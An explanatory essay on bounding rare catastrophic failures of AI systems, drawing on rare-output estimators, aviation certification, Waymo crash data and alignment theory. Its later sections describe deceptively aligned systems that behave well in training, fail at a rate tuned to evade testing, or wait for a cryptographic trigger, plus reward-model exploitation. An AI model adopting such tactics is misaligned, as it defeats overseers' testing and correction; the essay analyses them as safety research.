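Even a very good estimate of a failure probability may not show whether failure is possible. Suppose half the functions in a collection never output 1, and the other half output 1 on exactly one of N possible inputs. Nobody can quickly tell which half a function belongs to. For each function, 1/(2N) is a reasonable estimate of the probability of a 1, and it is correct on average over the collection. But it is wrong for every function, because the true value is either 0 or 1/N. If a 1 stands for a catastrophe,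 a regulator needs to know which value is the true one.

### Tests on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimators on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random strings of eight types, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish words or Python code. The rare event was a harmless one in which the model's top prediction for the next token was a particular target token.

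The reference probabilities came from running each model on 4.3 billion strings of each type, and the selected targets had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to find most of these events. The reference probabilities were also uncertain at the lower end, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

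Two of the four estimators used importance sampling. One sampled individual tokens more often if they tended to favor the target. The other changed strings one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that favored the target together.

The remaining two estimators extrapolated from the model's internal values without looking for an input that triggered the target. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score of any token. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, split the model's final internal state for each string into a part that favored the target and a remainder. It then combined every part with every remainder, as if they were independent. With 65,536 of each, this gave 4.3 billion artificial states, and the estimate was the share of them that would produce the target.

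Both importance-sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve did barely better than giving the same well-chosen number for every target. Of the two importance-sampling methods, the one that handles tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the one that looks for combinations worked better on the larger ones.

Wu and Hilton nevertheless want to develop methods that don't search. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 seemingly random bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. Treating the output as random immediately gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this is essentially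 adversarial training, but other estimators might reduce failures that no search can find.

The experiments differ greatly from the assistant's case. The random strings had independent tokens, and the events were single tokens, which a developer could simply block. A catastrophe would more likely involve a long answer or a series of actions.

### When the ranking depends on the cost of errors

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

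$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so each method's estimates were first adjusted with a formula fitted using the true probabilities of other targets. A tester with a real system wouldn't have those probabilities.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same benchmark with a score that stays finite for estimates of zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. It also introduces an estimator that applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal activations instead of its input text.

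When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new estimator was the best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better, because its estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest events. The importance-sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest targets because they found no string that produced the target.

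Someone assessing catastrophic risk might therefore prefer the method that overestimates, but it could underestimate for another model, because its errors come from treating related parts of the activations as independent. The new estimator has a similar weakness, because it relies on a curve fitted to ordinary activations. Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates, on the hexadecimal strings, to a poor fit in the tail of that curve.

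### Cumulant propagation

The most accurate calculation from weights so far applies to untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They set the weights at random, then used those weights to calculate each network's average output over inputs that follow a bell curve, without running the network on any input.

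Their method, cumulant propagation, follows the distribution of the units' values from layer to layer. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve, such as skewness.

A single unit shows why the higher orders matter. Suppose its input follows a standard bell curve. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so the output has an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. A bell curve with that average and standard deviation exceeds 3 about four times in a million. The unit's actual output exceeds 3 whenever its input does, which is about 1,350 times in a million.

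In a wide network, each unit in the next layer adds up hundreds of such outputs with random weights. The sum is much closer to a bell curve, and a few higher-order cumulants can correct most of the remaining difference. For a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error shrinks like 1/w^K, where w is the number of units per layer and K is the highest order they track. Random sampling takes about w times as much computation to reach the same small error.

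Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also tests its method on rare events, by estimating how often a final unit's input exceeds 3 in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. The calculation took about as much compute as N_s = 5,695 random samples. The paper reports that the relative error was sometimes below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N_s, or about 1.8 in a million. With 5,695 samples, the typical error at that probability is ten times the probability itself, so guessing zero would be more accurate. Reducing the error to 30% would take about 6 million samples. The method outperformed the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N_s.

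These results do not yet apply to any trained system. In a trained network, particular higher-order departures from a bell curve can matter much more, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. The algorithm also does worse in deeper networks. In the tests of average outputs, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. The comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current software often takes longer to run than sampling.

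In 2026, the Alignment Research Center and the competition platform AIcrowd began a contest with $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms. Participants receive the weights of random networks and must estimate the average value of each unit in the last layer within a fixed computing budget. They may use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) sets the final deadline at October 17, so there are no results yet.

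One contest entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), reports a score 4.2 times better than random sampling on 50 public networks from the first phase. It uses a fixed set of carefully spaced inputs, so it is closer to an improved form of sampling than to a calculation from the weights. The contest scores estimates of averages, so a method that wins it may not estimate the probability of rare events well.

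### Accuracy that can't be checked

To certify the assistant, a tester needs a limit on the error for that particular system. The 30% figure for cumulant propagation is a typical error over many random networks, and such an average can hide bad cases just as an average over requests can. By Markov's inequality, a root-mean-square error of 30% would still allow up to about 11% of networks with the same failure probability to have estimates ten times too low.

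The experiments give little support for measuring a method's error on more common failures and assuming that it stays the same for rarer ones. The advantage of Wu and colleagues' method disappears at low enough probabilities, and quadratic logit decomposition overestimates most for the rarest tokens. When Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between two models for generating test requests, the forecasts tended to be too high, and this error grew as they forecast further ahead.

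The 1-in-n limit doesn't apply to evidence from the weights, so a future method might have a proven bound on its error, at least for systems designed to be easy to analyze. But none of the estimators described here has such a bound for a trained language model.

The forecasts are useful as warnings. If the tester forecasts 0.3 catastrophic answers a day, she can examine the requests with the highest elicitation probabilities and fix the assistant before it fails. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to track the highest elicitation probability during deployment, to see whether the system is getting closer to a failure. A reassuring forecast is much harder to rely on, because she would still need about 30 billion answers without a catastrophe to confirm a forecast of one in 10 billion requests.

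## How do aviation and self-driving cars handle failures too rare to test for?

Aircraft engineers have worked with failure rates this low for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set a limit for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, not counting software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, don't consider this limit excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of a failure in any one critical system, and each aircraft has many such systems. Littlewood and Strigini also see no good reason to exempt software from a limit that applies to everything else on board.

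### One failure in a billion hours

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Testing several copies at once is faster, but Butler and Finelli note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, that such systems are so expensive that developers can rarely afford to test more than ten. Ten copies would still take 34,000 years, and 1,000 airliners flying ten hours a day would take about 820 years.

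Running the tests faster than real time helps only some systems. Software fails on particular inputs, so what matters is how many inputs it has to handle correctly. Butler and Finelli calculate how long a tester would wait, on average, for one failure of a system that only just meets its target:

$$\text{test time} \approx \frac{R\,K\,t}{P}$$

Here R is the time one test takes, K the number of inputs per hour in service, t the length of a mission and P the failure probability allowed per mission. Their example allows a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A flight-control computer handles at least ten inputs a second, so if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.1 million years. For a system that receives one input a day, it would take 1.3 years, but few systems that control an aircraft are that slow.

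Developers also fix the faults they find, and reliability growth models are meant to predict the failure rate after the last fix from the failures observed before it. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if each further fix reduced the rate by the same factor, as they assumed, the last fault that had to be removed to reach the required failure rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

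Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the system less. In one command-and-control system, raising the average time between failures 3.6-fold took almost 12 times as much testing in total. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without a failure can give confidence that it hasn't.

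### Programs that fail together

Engineers often protect hardware with redundancy. If three computers do the same job and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two of them fail at once. Some developers have tried this with software by having separate teams write three programs from one specification. If each program fails on a given input with probability p, and the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail is

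$$3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 3p^2$$

With p at one in a million, this is 3 in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. A tester could check each program's failure rate separately with about 3 million inputs, so if the programs failed independently, a feasible test would give evidence that the system's failure rate is extremely low. But if all three programs always fail on the same inputs, the system has a 0.36% chance of failing in any given hour, more than 300,000 times as high as if they failed independently.

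John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently in a 1986 experiment. As Butler and Finelli describe it, 27 versions each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and other researchers confirmed the result.

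Part of the reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that programs can fail together even if the teams have no influence on one another, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. The chance that two programs both fail on a random input is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))$$

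where p is the average of θ. The two programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 0.7% of inputs are hard, and a program has a 10% chance of failing on each of them and never fails on the others. A single program fails on 0.07% of all inputs, and two programs both fail on 0.007%. The second program makes a joint failure ten times rarer than a single one, where independence would have made it about 1,400 times rarer.

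Testing can refute the claim that programs fail independently, but it can't confirm it at the level aviation needs. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but the true rate might be once in 10 million. At that higher rate, a hundred-year test would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

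### What certification uses instead

The committee behind DO-178, the main standard for airliner software, considered requiring numerical limits on software errors and decided against it. Littlewood and Strigini quote its explanation that the available methods did not give trustworthy enough results. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a more recent passage that omits guidance on models that predict reliability from the development record, for much the same reason.

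Certifiers therefore look mainly at how a company developed its software. They expect documented plans and requirements, reviews, and tests that exercise the program's logic thoroughly. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Analysts also look for weak points by asking, for each part of a design, what would happen if it failed. Numerical estimates have traditionally covered only physical failures, such as a component wearing out.

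Design rules make this analysis easier. Littlewood and Strigini recommend simple designs, small changes to systems with a good record, and safety functions that run on separate hardware so that errors elsewhere can't affect them. Formal proofs can also help, but a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality.

As statistical evidence, a good process is weak. Suppose a company has used the same method n times and every product met its target. An assessor with no prior opinion about the method should put the chance of another success at

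$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten successes this probability is 11/12, so the next product has about an 8% chance of missing its target. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that we know the old ones met their target, even though testing could not confirm it.

Some regulators avoid the problem by requiring less of each piece of software. In the early 1990s, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let analysts assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A tester can confirm that rate with about 30,000 realistic demands. If a plant needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years, a shutdown system with that failure rate would fail in an emergency about once in 100,000 years. This calculation again assumes independence, and it would be meaningless if the same fault both caused the emergency and disabled the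 shutdown system.

Defenders of the qualitative approach can point to extremely reliable products, whose records support the methods used to build them but do not establish the failure rate of a new design when it enters service. Telephone switches in the US Bell system, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such products exist, but the products' owners learned how reliable they were from the long use of many copies.

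### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who believes in a good process can treat that belief as a prior and update it with test results. Littlewood and Strigini show that if she has no prior opinion, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another t hours without one. So to claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test, she essentially has to believe it before the test starts.

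Few experts could defend a full prior in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less, such as an expert being at least 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than one in a billion hours. Of the priors consistent with that statement, the assessor then uses the one that gives the least favorable conclusion. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue for treating confidence in such claims formally, because certainty is rarely possible and expert judgment will probably remain part of the evidence.

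Let θ now stand for the expert's confidence that the failure rate is at most ε per hour. The assessor wants to claim that it is at most L, which is higher than ε. The least favorable prior puts all of θ at exactly ε, because lower rates would get more credit for a clean test. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above L, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as it can be. After t hours without a failure, her confidence in the claim is at least

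$$\frac{\theta\,e^{-\varepsilon t}}{\theta\,e^{-\varepsilon t} + (1-\theta)\,e^{-Lt}}$$

The table applies this to an expert who has some confidence in a rate of one in a billion hours and an assessor who wants to claim only one in 100 million.

| Hours without a failure | Expert 50% sure | Expert 90% sure | Expert 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 million | 50.2% | 90.1% | 99.0% |
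| 100 million | 71.1% | 95.7% | 99.6% |
| 300 million | 93.7% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

A million hours of faultless running, which would take one machine 114 years, hardly changes the result. An expert who says 99% instead of 90% adds more confidence than 100 million such hours. If the assessor wants to claim the original one in a billion, L equals ε and the formula gives θ however long the test lasts, because all the doubt may lie just above the limit, where no realistic test can detect it.

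Testing does more to limit how bad the system can be if the expert is wrong. Before any test, if there is a 10% chance that the expert is wrong, the chance that the system fails in its first hour could be as high as 10%. After a million hours without a failure, the chance of failure in the next hour is at most about 4 in 100 million, even with the least favorable prior, which is still 40 times the limit for airliners.

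The method shows what the expert contributed but does not justify it. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software engineers have often made very strong claims for particular development methods with little evidence.

### Machine-learned components in aircraft

Machine learning weakens the process evidence too. Delseny and colleagues point out that a learned component's behavior depends largely on data, whereas ordinary software follows written instructions. An inspector can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but not to particular weights in a network. Their working group limited its analysis to systems that finish learning before they enter service, and listed data quality, robustness and verifiability among the main obstacles to certification.

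In a 2024 concept paper on systems that assist or work with people, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed learning assurance, which extends process evidence to data collection and model training. It also asks developers for generalization bounds. Such a bound can't show that a component's failure rate is close to one in a billion hours, because no developer has billions of independent, labeled examples. The rest of the aircraft's design has to provide the remaining safety.

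A developer can do better for some narrow tasks. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) describes a way to train a small network that never underestimates quantities such as a vehicle's braking distance. The method assumes that the true quantity never decreases when any input increases, which may hold for braking distance when the inputs are speed and load.

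They divide the possible conditions into boxes. In each box, the mildest conditions form the lowest corner y and the most severe form the highest corner y′. They then build a network g that also never decreases, by allowing only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions, and require g(y) to be at least f(y′) for every box. For any conditions x in a box,

$$g(x) \ge g(y) \ge f(y') \ge f(x)$$

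so the network never underestimates, even in conditions that nobody tested. This is a worst-case guarantee from a finite number of measurements, and the assumption about f supplies everything the measurements don't. On a regular grid, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten steps per input give 1,000 boxes for three inputs and 10 billion for ten. Gauffriau and colleagues reduce this by using larger boxes where f changes little, but the method still suits only problems with a moderate number of inputs.

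### Driverless miles

Fatal crashes are rare for any one driver but common enough across a large fleet to count. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans were dying at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. With no deaths in the test and 95% confidence, the distance is

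$$\frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now driven about that far. It reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and more than 270 million by the end of June. The table compares its crashes up to March with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo reports.

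| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 156 | about 863 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed | about 66 | about 371 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 50 | 94% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. With three serious crashes, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is 7.8, less than a sixth of the human figure. The estimates for individual cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about eight over the same distance, so a count of zero is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only 1.2, and a fleet exactly as safe as them would have a 29% chance of no serious crashes.

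An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, also found that Waymo's cars have fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, gives their rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, counting only crashes that a driver would normally report to the police. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The comparison isn't perfect, because the human average includes drunk and tired drivers, and Waymo's cars tend to use slower streets.

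The data don't yet show whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious-injury crashes, so its three or so serious crashes up to March could include anywhere from zero to three fatal ones. At the national rate used in the RAND calculation, we would expect about 2.4 deaths over the distance driven by then. Even a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 9% chance of causing no deaths over that distance. The 275 million miles required by the calculation also assume no deaths. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. The national rate of 1.09 is only a rough standard because it includes highways and country roads, and Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average.

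A fleet with 94% fewer serious crashes probably also has fewer fatal ones. That inference assumes that the two have similar causes, as they mostly do for human drivers. Software faults could be an exception, because cars that run the same program can all make the same mistake. One faulty update could cause many crashes in a short time, and miles driven on older versions provide little evidence of how likely that is.

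The conditions are also changing. Waymo says the cities it served had no significant snowfall, so neither its record nor the human figures include such weather. In July 2026, it announced that it would soon start driving in Denver without a human specialist and was testing its system on a new type of car.

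## When is a bound on the average enough?

Most systems need far less certainty than an airliner. Suppose a library uses a program to label 50,000 old photographs. Staff check a random sample of the labels and conclude that at most 1% of all the labels are wrong. That bound is enough for the library because the program will label a limited number of photographs, all from the collection that the staff sampled. One wrong label also doesn't make the others worse, and a librarian who notices it can correct it.

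The assistant from the earlier sections may differ from this program on all these points. It answers 10 million requests a day, from people who may want it to fail. Its failures can depend on one another, and some may be impossible to undo.

### How often the system runs

If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}$$

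This is never more than Np, so a catastrophe is unlikely if N times the upper bound on p is well below 1. The table uses a bound of 3 in 100,000, which the rule of three gives after 100,000 test answers with no catastrophe.

| Requests in service | Expected failures at the ceiling | Chance of at least one failure at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
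| 100,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 300 | practically 100% |

A hospital that wants the assistant's advice on 300 unusual cases could rely on this test if it accepts a risk of up to about 1%, but the developer of a public service could not rely on it.

The developer also has to count uses in the same unit during the test and in service. An AI agent, which carries out a task through a series of actions, might take ten actions on a test task and 1,000 on a real one. If every action is equally risky, a ceiling of 3 in 100,000 per test task becomes about 3 in 1,000 per real task. The true figure could be higher if the risk grows as a task goes on, because short test tasks don't include late actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the related point that a model's persistence on long tasks gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

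### Users who look for failures

The bound also requires deployment requests to come from the same distribution as the test requests. If one ordinary request in a billion gets a catastrophic answer, an assistant that handles 10 million ordinary requests a day would fail this way about once in 100 days. If 1,000 users also made 100 attempts each per day to cause a catastrophe, and one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, they would cause ten a day, although their attempts would make up only 1% of the traffic.

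The Alignment Research Center notes that users often get around an AI system's restrictions shortly after its release, despite the developer's efforts. These users may also put more resources into finding workarounds than the developer's red team did.

A tester can partly prepare for this by sampling from a broader distribution, for example by adding noise to ordinary requests or having other AI systems modify them. At the extreme, she could sample uniformly from all possible texts up to some length, which would give every dangerous request of that length or shorter some probability, but nearly all of the texts would be gibberish. The Alignment Research Center thinks that reducing failures on random inputs might still make a system safer in practice. But a low failure rate on random texts would not bound the failure rate for real users, because their requests could be a tiny share of all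 possible texts.

### Optimization against a reward model

Training can also move a system away from the distribution used to measure its error. Many developers first fit a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then train an assistant to give answers the reward model rates highly. The reward model may be accurate on average over its training data, but the second step pushes the assistant toward whichever answers the model rates highest, and those may be rare in that data.

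Lukas and five co-authors, including Leon Lang and Joar Skalse, analyzed this problem in a paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML. They define the reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward, as a share of the reward's full range. They judge the resulting policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst:

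$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi) = \frac{\max_\pi J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi)}{\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)}$$

J(π) is the total true reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. A data distribution is safe, in the paper's terminology, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

Their first result is encouraging. If the data give some probability to every combination of situation and action, the distribution is safe once ε is small enough. A sufficient condition is

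$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{range}\,J}{\mathrm{range}\,R}\cdot D_{\min}\cdot L$$

Here R is the true reward, γ is the factor by which a reward's weight shrinks at each step, and D_min is the smallest probability the data give any combination. The part of the formula before D_min is at most 1/√2, so if the rarest combination has a probability of one in a trillion and the regret limit is 10%, the average error has to be below about 7 in 100 trillion. Lukas and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve this condition by more than a factor of √2.

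Developers could not confirm such a small error, so they have to accept a larger ε. The guarantee then fails if some bad policy, with regret of at least L, visits only situation-action pairs whose total probability in the data is below ε. A reward model could be correct everywhere except on those pairs, where it gives the maximum reward. Its average error would be below ε, because it is wrong on less than a fraction ε of the data. But the bad policy would earn the maximum reward at every step, so no other policy could score higher, and the second training step might select it.

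Lukas and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that can answer dangerous requests in many styles, such as different languages. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reward model's training examples is a harmful answer in one rare language, and the reward model wrongly gives these answers the top score. The mistake adds at most 0.01% to its average error. Training with this reward model can then teach the chatbot to answer every dangerous request in that language. If the chatbot receives 10 million requests a day and one in 50 is dangerous, it gives 200,000 harmful answers a day.

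Collecting different data may not help, because there can be many bad policies. Suppose there are at least 1/ε of them, and no two share a combination of situation and action. The probabilities of their combinations in the data add up to at most 1, so at least one policy's combinations have a total probability of at most ε. This is true of every data distribution, so every one is unsafe. At ε = 0.1%, this takes 1,000 bad policies.

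Developers usually add a penalty that discourages the assistant from moving far from an earlier version. Lukas and colleagues show that if the reward error is small enough, the new policy will have lower regret than the earlier version, unless the earlier version was already optimal once the penalty is included. But the data distribution is still unsafe if the combinations a worst-case policy produces are rare enough in the data. How rare they have to be depends on the penalty.

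These theorems show that bad reward models exist, but not how often training produces them. Lukas and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case, and they regard their results as weak evidence that basic alignment methods are not ready for high-stakes use. A developer can avoid the problem by testing the finished assistant on fresh requests, since the rule of three then applies to the policy itself. But she needs people or another independent check to grade the answers, because the reward model would assign its highest scores to exactly those answers that exploit its errors.

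### A constant, tiny chance of failure

A test that matched deployment perfectly would still miss failures too rare to appear in it. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2020) proposed having people answer questions picked at random from the pool that a system will later work through. The system learns from those answers and then handles the rest of the pool, so training and deployment questions come from the same distribution.

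In the discussion of this proposal, Daniel Kokotajlo described a failure it would not prevent. Suppose the system trains on n questions and then answers 10n more. It can't tell training from deployment, but it could give a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10n). It would then have a 90.5% chance of getting through training without a catastrophe and a 63% chance of causing at least one afterward. Christiano agreed that his method bounds only average quality, and that failures too rare to appear in training need some other remedy. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, also agreed with Kokotajlo.

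The Alignment Research Center raises the same possibility for deceptively aligned systems, which behave well during training so that they can cause harm later. Such a system doesn't need to recognize when it is in training. It will typically spend more time in service than in training, so a low constant probability of failure is enough for it to cause harm in service.

For n = 100,000, Kokotajlo's system fails once in a million questions, just like system B in the two-system argument, but a regulator should have different beliefs about the two before the test. An accidental flaw can have any failure probability, and a larger test is more likely to expose it. A system that knows n and sets its own failure rate to 1/(10n) has a 90.5% chance of passing however large n is. A regulator who thought there was a 10% chance of facing such a system could lower that estimate only to 9.1%, even after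 a billion answers without a failure.

A system could also wait for a signal. In the Alignment Research Center's example, it picks a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve eventually, and acts catastrophically when it sees the solution. Until someone solves the puzzle, testers can't write an input that contains the solution. The failure therefore has zero probability in every test they can run, so a larger sample would not reveal it.

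### Simulating the whole deployment

A developer might reply that she doesn't have to exclude every rare failure, only to make a catastrophe during deployment unlikely. If she can simulate the entire deployment, she can run m simulations, each as long as the real one, and release the system only if none contains a catastrophe. Let P be the chance that a single run contains one. The chance that all m simulations are clean and the real deployment is not is

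$$P\,(1-P)^m \;\le\; \frac{1}{m+1}\left(\frac{m}{m+1}\right)^m \approx \frac{1}{e\,m}$$

The left-hand side is largest when P is 1/(m + 1), so with 100 simulations, the chance of releasing a system that then causes a catastrophe is at most 0.37%. This bound holds for any P, even if the system chose its failure rate based on m. Kokotajlo's system was dangerous because its training was only a tenth as long as its deployment.

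The number of graded answers needed is large but doesn't grow exponentially. Simulating one day of the assistant's service 100 times requires a billion graded answers, and simulating one year 100 times requires 365 billion.

The argument also assumes that the real deployment is like one more random draw from the simulations. This is a strong assumption if the system can read current text, because it could work out the date or find out whether someone has solved the puzzle. The developer could try to remove such clues by training and testing the system only in artificial worlds that are drawn at random from a very broad distribution and have no connection to the real world.

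The real world would then have to be one of the worlds in that distribution. The 0.37% is an average over all of them, and the whole risk could lie in ours. If the real world has probability w in the distribution, the bound on its risk is therefore 0.37% divided by w, by the same arithmetic that limited the error rate in a small group of inputs. If w is below 0.37%, this bound exceeds 100% and gives no information. A distribution broad enough to contain something like our world would probably give it a far smaller probability than that. A system that learned only from artificial worlds would also probably not be much use in this one.

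### Copies that fail together

A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and every copy has the same flaws. Suppose the model fails on one request in a million, which comes to ten failures a day on average. The failures might occur one at a time, or 10,000 might occur on one day in every 1,000, when some event prompts many people to ask the same kind of question.

The average rate is the same in both cases, but the second is much harder to detect. A tester who collects 100,000 requests over 30 days has sampled only 30 days, so she has a 97% chance of missing the bad day. Grading every answer from those 30 days would not change that chance. For 95% confidence that bad days occur less often than once in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 days without one.

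Simultaneous failures can also do more harm than the same number spread over several years. If one trading program sells a share by mistake, the market can absorb it, but if 10,000 copies sell at the same moment, the price may collapse. The harm from each decision then depends on what the other copies do, so an average of losses on individual decisions doesn't measure it. The tester would have to define a loss for the whole market over a day, and each day would count as one observation. Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* mentions that his research program has a similar gap, because it doesn't cover harm from interactions between agents that are each safe alone.

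### Low stakes and high stakes

The library could tolerate wrong labels because staff can correct them. Christiano generalizes this idea in *Low stakes alignment*. He defines stakes as low when no handful of decisions matters much by itself, so that what matters is average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The definition also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources from people.

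When each decision matters little, the developer can train on the decisions that actually come up and doesn't have to anticipate difficult ones. If the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining will correct it, and the total harm in the meantime will be small.

Christiano also states this formally. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of the future if the system gives output y at step t and behaves as intended from then on. Let ρ be the largest difference that the choice of a single output can make to this value, and let k be the number of steps before the developer can retrain on new data. The goal is that over T steps, the system falls short of a well-behaved one by no more than a constant times

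$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

To see where this comes from, let y_t be the output that the system gives at step t and y*_t the output that a well-behaved system would give. After step t, the expected value of the future is U_t(y_t). This equals U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}), because both assume good behavior from step t + 1 on. The total shortfall is therefore the sum of the shortfalls at each step:

$$\sum_{t} \big[\,U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\,\big]$$

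Developers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the system slightly after each new piece of data. If the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, so that every downhill path leads to the lowest point) and the well-behaved system stays fixed, this method keeps the sum to the order of ρ√T when k is 1. The inputs don't have to come from a fixed distribution, so the result holds under distribution shift.

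For the assistant, let a step be one day's answers, with retraining every night, so k is 1. If no answer can do more harm than one typing error, ρ is 10 million. Leaving out the constant factor, the shortfall after a year is about 190 million typing errors, or 0.05 per answer. After four years, the shortfall per answer is about half that. If one answer can do as much harm as a million typing errors, the shortfall after a year is 52,000 typing errors per answer. A harm that nobody can repair doesn't fit the definition, because retraining comes too late.

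Christiano acknowledges that neural networks don't have convex loss functions, so his argument about them is informal. He argues that any difficulty in training would also limit the well-behaved system used for comparison. The argument also needs a training objective that measures how good each decision was. Nobody can measure this exactly, because the effects of a decision may take years to appear.

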